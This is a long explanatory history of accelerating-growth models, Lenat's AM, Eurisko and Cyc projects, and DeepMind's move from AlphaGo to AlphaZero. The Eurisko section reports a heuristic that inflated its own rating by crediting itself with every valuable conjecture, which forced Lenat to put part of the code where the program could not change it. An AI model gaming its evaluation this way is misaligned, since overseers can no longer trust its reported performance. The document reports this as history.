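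Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. The population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, then 0.073 percent a year until 1600, and about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Across the whole record, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Two things that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so Kremer also compared places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Under his model, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they had more people. By 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but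 less than a tenth of that density, and the Australians were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population.

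The loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Kremer's full model allows for this. Population growth in the model rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich, so ideas eventually raise incomes instead of population. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020, whereas on von Foerster's curve it keeps rising.

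### Roodman's curve and its infinity

Output growth did not slow as much as population growth, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted the accelerating curve to output instead. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added randomness to the equation, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions could push an economy off course for centuries, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either side. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance that output never reaches infinity in the model is practically zero.

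Roodman's curve builds on ordinary growth theory. Robert Solow's standard model of the 1950s assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman lets the economy invest in technology as well. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises every input to 2. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest. Each input gains 4 units and reaches 6, three times its previous level, and output rises ninefold to 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

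Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. The equations treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay rules out infinity. The equations also leave out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He compares the infinity to the failure of older physics near the speed of light, where something the model ignores starts to matter. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could grow or shrink a great deal.

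The single curve also fits some of the historical data poorly. When it is fitted only to data from before 1820, actual output in that year falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was similarly high, even after allowing for earlier growth. So the nineteenth century looks more like a break than random variation around a smooth trend, which favours Hanson. But growth since 1990 has been slower than both Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred model predict. The latter implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19.

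### How much of the record is guesswork

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so Kremer relied on estimates by the historical demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The main alternatives offer little independent support. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, Angus Maddison's well-known series draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. De Long himself warned, in a paper on Equitable Growth's website, that agreement among the authorities does not make their estimates correct.

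Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took this objection furthest in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also found that the best-grounded of the newer archaeological datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thought a one-off change explained that at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers, and a one-off change gives no reason to expect another.

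The early population figures are weak evidence of accelerating growth, because an error in one estimate can reverse the trend. By Kremer's estimates, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,140 years between then and 1500, which suggests that growth accelerated. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times his estimate, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which would mean growth slowed.

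Paul Christiano accepted most of this in his reply to Garfinkel but drew a different conclusion. He argued that the data from before 1500 are too poor to either support or refute acceleration, and that the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up in a way that three steady modes fit terribly. He also thought one noisy curve was a simpler hypothesis than several modes with separate growth rates and starting dates. Roodman, replying under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, objected that Garfinkel had tested too strict a claim. Any consistent rise in the growth rate is enough for the curve to reach infinity, even if the rate doesn't rise in proportion to output. In Roodman's own fit, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5. He conceded that growth may come in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over. But he pointed out that Hanson's modes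 also explode if they continue, because a mode in which the economy doubles in days would be followed by one in which it doubles in seconds.

Garfinkel's criticism seems right. The ancient figures can't be used to tell which of the two readings is correct. They also can't show that another acceleration is due, so the case for one has to rest on the mechanism that would cause it.

### Machines in place of the missing people

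Kremer's loop depends on a growing number of minds, which births no longer supply. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a version in which each advance makes the next one harder, so technology grows steadily only while the number of researchers keeps growing. In Kremer's illustrative numbers for this version, technology grows by 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent. If population growth falls to half a percent, technological growth eventually falls to 1 percent, and if population stops growing, progress slows toward zero.

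If AI lets machines do the work of people, output once again produces more workers, because an economy can build machines as fast as it can pay for them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the fall in birth rates to explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years and then levelled off in the richest countries. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in about two years and eight months. Most standard models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for still more capital.

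*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same substitution in Jones's equation. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power available, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, *A*. The yearly increase in *A* is then proportional to:

*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. When λ is larger than β, *A* grows faster than exponentially even if the number of chips stays fixed. The numbers Kremer used for human research correspond to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, so an economy that would progress at a steady 2 percent with human researchers would grow faster than exponentially with AI researchers. These values describe technology in general and may be wrong for AI software, but they illustrate how much growth depends on whether new researchers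 have to be born or can be copied.

Hanson reached a similar view by asking which innovation could speed up everything. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so a substitute for human labour would affect nearly the whole economy, whereas improvements in farming, mining or transport would each affect only a small part. He thought the likeliest substitute was a detailed computer copy of a human brain. The first might cost billions and the millionth only thousands, and owners could train a few copies intensively and then duplicate the best. Growth could explode even if these machines were no cleverer than people. They would replace human workers but still depend on human expertise, because each would start with whatever the scanned person knew.

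The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can sharply change what such models predict. When AI replaces all labour, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate. If doubling them all slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity. This is a good objection to predictions of infinite growth but a weaker one to predictions of explosive growth, because growth can slow only gradually when returns diminish. If output rises with the 0.9th power of capital, for example, the growth rate only halves, say from 30 to 15 percent a year, by the time capital has grown a thousandfold.

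### Nordhaus's tests and the models of 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) asked whether any of this was visible in American statistics. The price of a standard computation had fallen by about 53 percent a year since 1940, but he argued that this alone implies nothing about the whole economy, because people also need physical goods such as food. Suppose computing accounts for half the cost of everything and always has to be combined with labour and materials in fixed proportions. Even if computing became free, output could at most double. If firms can instead replace labour and materials with computing, computing's share of production keeps rising, and the economy ends up growing about as fast as its fastest part, or faster. Nordhaus therefore thought the effect on growth depended on how easily computing can replace labour and materials.

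In one of his simulations, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the two are moderately good substitutes. Growth then accelerates without limit. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that, oddly, the rate of innovation never changes. As in Mokyr's two-sector example, the economy speeds up because its fast-growing part becomes a larger share of the whole.

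Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as a singularity approaches, in a study published in its final version as Nordhaus (2021). Productivity growth should be rising, for example, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 percent. It was rising, but too slowly for a singularity to arrive before 2100, according to the summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. Only two of the six tests were positive. The tests are sensible, but a negative result in 2015 is weak evidence about 2030, because they extrapolate from years when computers could replace few workers and because national totals respond late to a sector that is still small, as they did to steam.

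Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios that range from Daron Acemoglu's modest boost to the forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. A scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes twenty years, falls between them. At the historical trend of 2.07 percent a year that the study uses, world output doubles in 34 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could tell real acceleration from steady exponential growth, since the two look alike at first.

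Most of these models treat AI as a worker that arrives already trained. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model the training too. In their model, a machine gets better at a task as data about that task builds up. Doing the work produces this data, such as call transcripts or a law firm's old cases, so workers help to train their own replacements. With a fixed stock of capital, automation may begin quickly but always ends slowly, because people keep the tasks for which data is scarce and machines are still not worth the cost. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/*t*, for instance, it would be 10 percent in year 10, 1 percent in year 100 and 0.1 percent in year 1,000.

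When firms can also accumulate capital, output instead explodes in finite time while wages stagnate, even if data has steeply diminishing returns and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Unlike Nordhaus, Farboodi and colleagues do not have to assume that labour and capital are good substitutes across the economy from the start, because automation gradually makes them so. But the result relies on the assumption that useful data keeps accumulating after machines have taken over a task. The model therefore treats records of machines at work as a source of further improvement, with no expert left to correct them.

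## Cyc: hand-entered knowledge meant to start machine learning

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, twice tried to build a program whose output would keep improving the program itself, but both stopped producing new ideas. He decided that they had started with too little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that all adults share. He hoped that after about ten years the program would hold enough to continue learning by reading. He worked on it until his death in 2023. Cyc was the most extensive early attempt to reach a takeoff point by supplying the human knowledge first.

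### How AM ran dry

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's 1976 doctoral project. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes how it worked. Lenat gave the program 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and always worked on the task with the best reasons.

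One heuristic was to take any operation on two things of the same kind and look at what happens when the two are identical. Addition then becomes doubling, and multiplication becomes squaring. Another was to look for whatever produces an extreme result. Applied to the divisors of a number, it picks out numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

AM arrived at the idea of numbers while looking for examples of equal sets. It chose pairs of sets at random, and hardly any were equal, so it applied a heuristic for such cases, which was to loosen the definition. AM's test for equality compared the first items of two lists and then compared the rest. Keeping only the first half of the test gave "has the same first item", which was not much use, but keeping only the second half gave "has the same length", which is the beginning of counting.

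In its longest run, an hour of computing time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat considered about half of them reasonable. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its performance then broke down because all its heuristics were about sets. To find any that applied to pairs of primes, it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition. It began to propose concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. The same thing happened after Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, and adding geometry heuristics only delayed the breakdown.

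Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat estimated that each interesting discovery depended on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. At that rate, 243 heuristics are enough for about 243 discoveries, and getting twice as many discoveries requires writing twice as many heuristics. In Turing's terms, AM was well below the critical size.

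### Eurisko and rules about rules

The obvious remedy was a program that could also discover heuristics. Lenat's second program, Eurisko, explored heuristics as a subject, alongside others such as number theory and circuit design.

The first difficulty was the programming language. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produced another such idea. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced something useless. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and its actions, and small changes then usually made sense. This progress came from Lenat rather than the program, because the new language contained much of his own understanding of what heuristics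 are like.

Eurisko is best known for winning a tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. Most players designed fleets of about twenty large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and opponents gave up within minutes. Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat reviewed its results every morning, discarding bad heuristics and adding others, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win.

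Eurisko could go badly wrong when left alone. One new heuristic rose to nearly the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the program could not change it. He had also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled its own work, but this always led to bugs.

Eurisko eventually ran out of new discoveries too. Lenat thought a hundred hand-written heuristics might lead to a thousand discoveries, and a hundred rules about heuristics to a thousand heuristics and ten thousand discoveries. The extra layer of rules makes the total ten times as large, but still finite. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote of AM's early promise that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared."

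### The thresholds of knowledge

People don't usually run dry in this way, and Lenat thought this was because they can compare a new problem with their huge stock of ordinary knowledge. He made the argument with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987, revised 1991) proposes three hypotheses and attaches a threshold to each.

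Their "knowledge principle" holds that a program does a difficult task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that task. Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut the number to about 14.7 million, and two further kinds of chemical knowledge cut it to about 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting one more type of measurement left a single structure.

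Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last until a program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner, which takes between 50 and 1,000 rules for many narrow jobs. Past that threshold, new rules cover rarer and rarer cases, so each one helps less. Within a single job, progress therefore levels off after the threshold rather than taking off.

The "breadth hypothesis" held that coping with unexpected situations requires general knowledge and analogies to past experience. A program that knows only about skin diseases might conclude that a rusty ten-year-old car has measles. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, on what usually works with machines, or on the last time the car broke down. The threshold for this kind of breadth is a large share of everything that people take for granted, estimated at roughly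 a million items. One estimate was based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 concepts each. Another, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, was based on a child acquiring about four lasting memories an hour until adulthood.

The third hypothesis, "empirical inquiry", was that researchers learn most from programs large enough to surprise them, because so little is known about intelligence. Nobody could say in advance whether a million items would be enough, so somebody had to enter them to find out.

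Lenat and Feigenbaum based their case for a takeoff on the claim that a system that starts with little knowledge will learn slowly. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They drew curves for three ways of acquiring knowledge, showing how the speed of each depends on how much the system already knows. Entry by hand goes at about the same pace throughout. Learning from text and conversation is hopeless at first, overtakes hand entry as the system's knowledge grows, and stops at the frontier of human knowledge, where there is no one left to learn from. Learning by discovery also speeds up with knowledge and is the only kind that works beyond the frontier. They therefore planned about a decade of hand entry, then about another decade of learning mainly by reading, followed by discovery. The first stage would take about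 two hundred person-years and cost $50 million.

The plan depended heavily on how quickly reading would add to the system's knowledge, which nobody had measured. Suppose the staff enter 100,000 items a year, and each year reading adds 10 percent of whatever the system already holds. Reading adds as much each year as the staff do once the system holds a million items, after about seven years. If reading adds only 1 percent, that point comes at ten million items, after about seventy years, although the two projects would look almost the same in the first few years.

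### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read a draft and wrote to both men in June 1987. He thought the paper would be a substantial contribution, but pointed out that everyone had always accepted the need for specialised knowledge, so the two men must mean to claim something stronger.

McCarthy doubted that knowledge could simply accumulate. Mycin, an expert system for diagnosing infections, had no information about events happening in time, or even about bacteria being organisms. McCarthy asked whether someone could add this knowledge as extra rules or would have to rewrite the program from scratch and, if a rewrite was necessary, whether everything would need rewriting again every five years. He guessed that Mycin needed a new foundation but that most of its rules could be kept.

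McCarthy also described a system with one file of facts about horses and another about children's birthday parties, but nothing to connect them. Suppose someone suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides. This raises questions about whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what the others will do while they wait, and what to do about children who are frightened. He thought a program would need logic or something equivalent to bring the two files together and answer such questions.

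Cyc's history supports him. Its builders began with frames, which are forms with labelled slots to fill in. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) lists simple sentences that frames handled badly, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things rather than two. Around 1990 the team moved to a logic-based language and had to re-enter much of what it had already written.

### What an entry looked like

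Cyc's staff worked through encyclopedia articles, but they mostly entered what the articles left out. Two of their test sentences said that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened. A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Lenat's other examples of what the staff entered include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

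In Cyc's language, the fact that croissants contain flour looks like this:

(implies (isa ?X Croissant) (ingredients ?X Flour))

In words, every croissant has flour as an ingredient. The program can combine this with other entries to reach conclusions that nobody entered. For example, if another entry is that people with a certain allergy should avoid flour, the program can infer that they should avoid croissants.

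Most entries were true only by default and only in some contexts. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The builders at first gave each entry a number for how certain it was, but found that people were making the numbers up, so they settled for stating that one entry was more likely than another.

One well-chosen entry could replace many others. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. The staff entered a single rule, that two occupations have little to do with each other unless one is a kind of the other, instead of about a million separate facts such as that surgeons are rarely masons. The number of entries is therefore only a rough guide to how much Cyc contained.

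### The forecasts and the record

The editorial *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) gave "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to its title. Cyc had about half a million entries at the time. Lenat expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994. From then on, he thought, it would be cheaper to let the system learn mostly by itself, partly from online texts, than to keep entering knowledge by hand.

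By 1995 the staff had entered about a million assertions (facts and rules), while the forecast had implied about fifty million entries. Lenat wrote that year that the original plan was to "prime the pump" with a million hand-made assertions. These would serve as "a critical mass" and let Cyc, from the mid-1990s, collect further knowledge by reading and machine learning. The million assertions were in place, but he wrote that the project was still moving toward that transition, and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

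| Year | Entered so far | What the project expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | – | About a decade of hand entry, then learning mainly by reading |
| 1989 | 0.5 million entries | Learning mostly on its own from the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | 1 million assertions | Great progress in reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public |
| 2005 | 2.2 million assertions | Learning from written texts at some later date |

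The last row comes from *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, a 2005 paper by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues at Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the project. It best shows how far Cyc could add to its own knowledge. Witbrock and colleagues conceded that common sense would take "substantially more knowledge" than they had entered in twenty years, but they thought Cyc by then held enough to make adding more easier.

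One Cyc tool suggested facts, such as things that cafés might sell, by searching web pages on a topic for words that Cyc already had entries for. A person could check about 600 suggestions an hour, and about 400 of them were true, but the tool produced only simple facts. Rules were much harder, and a human expert wrote about three an hour. When Witbrock and colleagues had a learning program derive rules from Cyc's facts, a reviewer could check about twenty an hour. Of these, 7.5 percent (one or two) were correct and another 35 percent (seven) needed only small changes. Cyc had made its staff perhaps two or three times as productive at writing rules, but a person still had to approve each one.

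In 2016, after 31 years, Lenat considered Cyc ready for commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors ask in plain English for patients who fitted a clinical study. People had to add more medical knowledge to Cyc for this, since it had not read the textbooks by itself.

Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, reports that it produced 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for the first stage. Liu found no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. But the cost of adding an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. This may mean that the stored knowledge had begun to help, or that staff were by then mostly entering customers'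 business rules, which were already written down.

### Hanson's defence of the premise

In 2008, while Cyc was still growing, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He added that Lenat built it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc." Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities.

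Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it, that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky answered only with a list of his earlier posts. Hanson took them to mean that probability works better than improvised logic, that being able to derive facts from general principles is better than being told them one at a time, and that words mean little without the mental machinery behind them. He doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this.

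The argument mattered to them because it had implications for takeoff. One team with a better idea might suddenly leave everyone else behind if clever design matters most, but this is less likely if a large stock of knowledge matters more, because knowledge takes a long time to gather. Hanson predicted that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's, since no other source was as large or as well organised. A commenter asked whether an AI might skip such databases and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web. Another participant thought that an AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before one able to use ordinary human writing. The first commenter turned out to be right, because language models learned from ordinary writing and their developers never needed Cyc.

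### A higher threshold or the wrong material

One explanation of Cyc's failure is that the threshold exists but is much higher than Lenat thought. He leaned this way himself. In Wired's *CYC-O*, an interviewer reminded him that his estimate of the rules needed had gone from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat said that he had badly underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million things had to be entered over the next decade. The 2005 results fit this explanation fairly well. Cyc's knowledge sped up the work, but far too little for the program to take over from its staff, as in the version of the calculation in which reading adds only 1 percent a year.

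However much knowledge the project has entered, the threshold could always be a little higher. A fairer test is whether the program does a growing share of the work of adding knowledge as its knowledge base grows. Cyc's knowledge base grew about sixtyfold between 1989 and the final count, and nothing on record suggests that the program ever came close to doing most of that work. Outsiders can't be sure, because Cycorp published little after the 1990s, but a company with a system that taught itself would have had good reason to announce it.

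The other explanation is that hand-written logic was the wrong form for the knowledge. Some of the best evidence comes from Witbrock and colleagues, who found that people have great difficulty writing rules and suspected a general mismatch between formal reasoning and the way people think about their own reasoning. Even specialists confused croissants in general with a particular croissant. The abandoned certainty numbers also support this explanation. People have a good sense of how likely things are but can't put figures on it, so much of what they know never made it into Cyc.

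The second explanation seems better, mainly because language models learned to read and write from text, without a hand-made stock of common sense. If the threshold had simply been higher, these models should have needed even more hand-entered knowledge than Cyc had.

### What language models say about Lenat's argument

Lenat and Feigenbaum made fun of colleagues who hoped for a short cut: "If only our neural net were big enough." In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", or in the same sentence with "feared" changed to "advocated". He was right about the statistics of the time, which mostly counted how often words appeared near each other. Language models, which also learn from statistics, now handle such sentences easily.

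Lenat's best argument was that nobody writes common sense down, so no program could get it by reading. But unstated facts affect which words people write next. In another of his examples, Mary pours water into a kettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. Lenat doesn't mention that the water is hot, but stories that begin this way are much more likely to continue with a burnt tongue than with a shiver. A model predicting the next word in an enormous number of stories will do better if it learns the connection between whistling kettles and hot water. So the text did contain common sense, in a form that Lenat didn't expect a machine to be able to use.

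Language models therefore disprove Lenat's claim that people had to enter common sense first, but not his warning about learning slowly. A person who read eight hours a day for seventy years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about three billion words. A model that trains on a trillion words reads more than three hundred times as much. It starts with almost no knowledge and learns very slowly relative to how much it reads, as Lenat predicted. He did not foresee that computers would become cheap enough for this not to matter.

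He was also right that intelligence takes a vast amount of knowledge. Stephen Wolfram, who built a large store of computable knowledge, agrees in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that an AI has to have lots of knowledge of the world built in, and says the open questions are how to encode it and how to use it. Language models got this knowledge from existing writing instead of hand-made entries.

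In the last stage of the plan, the system has to make discoveries of its own, because reading can take it only as far as the frontier of what people have written. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that nobody would know whether discovery speeds up or slows down beyond that frontier until a program had crossed it. Their only evidence came from AM and Eurisko, which had both slowed down.

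## From AlphaGo to AlphaZero: dropping the human games

In 2017 a program crossed that frontier, though only in the board game Go, without first learning what people knew. AlphaGo Zero, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, started with the rules, played against itself for three days, and then won all hundred games against the program that had defeated one of the world's best players. It is the clearest case showing that a system can stop needing expert data. DeepMind also measured the program's strength throughout training, so we can check whether progress sped up without the experts.

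In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. There are roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for a computer to search, so a program needs a way to judge which moves to consider.

### What the first AlphaGo took from people

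The AlphaGo of 2016 got this judgement from human games. Its policy network, which assigns a probability to every possible move, learned to predict the moves strong players had made in about 30 million positions from an internet Go server. DeepMind then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from any position. During a match, the policy network narrowed the program's search to likely moves, and the value network, together with fast simulated games, evaluated the resulting positions.

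The human games remained useful even after AlphaGo had trained through self-play. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo reports that the policy network trained through self-play won 80 percent of its games against the one trained only to imitate people. But the full program played better when the imitation-trained network guided its search, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

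### The search as teacher

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so the first moves it suggests are worthless.

Suppose that after some practice the network gives move A a probability of 40 percent and move B 10 percent. Before choosing, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and adds it to the averages for the moves along the way. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest value of:

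*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 79 of them to A and 4 to B. The second part of the formula is then 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B, so the search visits B next unless A's average result is better by more than 0.15. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highest but keeps checking the alternatives.

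Now suppose A turns out to lose a group of stones six moves later. Its average falls, and by the end B has 1,200 of the 1,600 visits and A only 200. The program stores 75 percent for B and 12.5 percent for A as the answer the network should have given. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner, and the program attaches that result to every position in the game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity (leaving out a small term that discourages extreme settings):

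(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result *z* and the predicted result *v*. The second part shrinks as the network's move probabilities *p* approach the search's probabilities π.

This works because the search plays much better than the network that guides it. Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above another wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice, and 5,185 with the search. The network therefore always has a stronger player to copy. It learns to choose, without searching, moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better guesses and finds stronger moves. A collection of human games can't improve in this way, so a network that copied it perfectly would have nothing left to learn from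 it.

The program also can't keep rating its play as good regardless of results, because the rules decide who won. If the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, games in which that group is captured will correct the error, provided such games occur.

### How much the human games were worth

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It used four of Google's AI chips, while the older version used 48. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise.

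The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DeepMind had changed the network as well as the training. When Silver and colleagues tested the design separately, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and combining the two old networks into one added around another 600. A fairer test used the new design for both players. One network was trained to predict human experts' moves, which it did 60.4 percent of the time, a record. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was still worse at predicting professionals' moves, so it had apparently learned a different way to play.

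That test compares self-play with imitation alone. The best evidence on starting with human games and then using self-play is AlphaGo Master, which used the new training method and network but began with human games and kept some hand-made inputs. Master's rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after forty days and 29 million games, reached 5,185 and beat Master 89–11. Most of the improvement over the old AlphaGo therefore came with the new method and network. Human games gave no lasting advantage, but it is less clear that they did harm, because Master's hand-made inputs may account for some of the gap.

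The program also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it greedily captured stones like a beginner, and after nineteen it used the basic ideas of influence and territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that were new to them. It learned ladders late, although human beginners learn these long chains of forced captures in their first lessons.

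### Chess, shogi and learning without the rules

Go suits this method well, since its rules are the same everywhere on the board. Chess is less regular, and the best chess programs relied on decades of refinement by human experts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They trained a separate network for each game, with nearly identical settings:

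| Game | Training | Overtook | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million games, 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million games, 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million games, 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

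Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with hand-made rules for judging positions. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions, such as a fixed minute for each move, had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match, reported in its 2018 paper, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

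The training times were short because 5,000 chips were playing games at once. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played in training. Its sample efficiency was very poor by human standards, but this hardly mattered because the program made its own data. The skill was also narrow, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account of these programs, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

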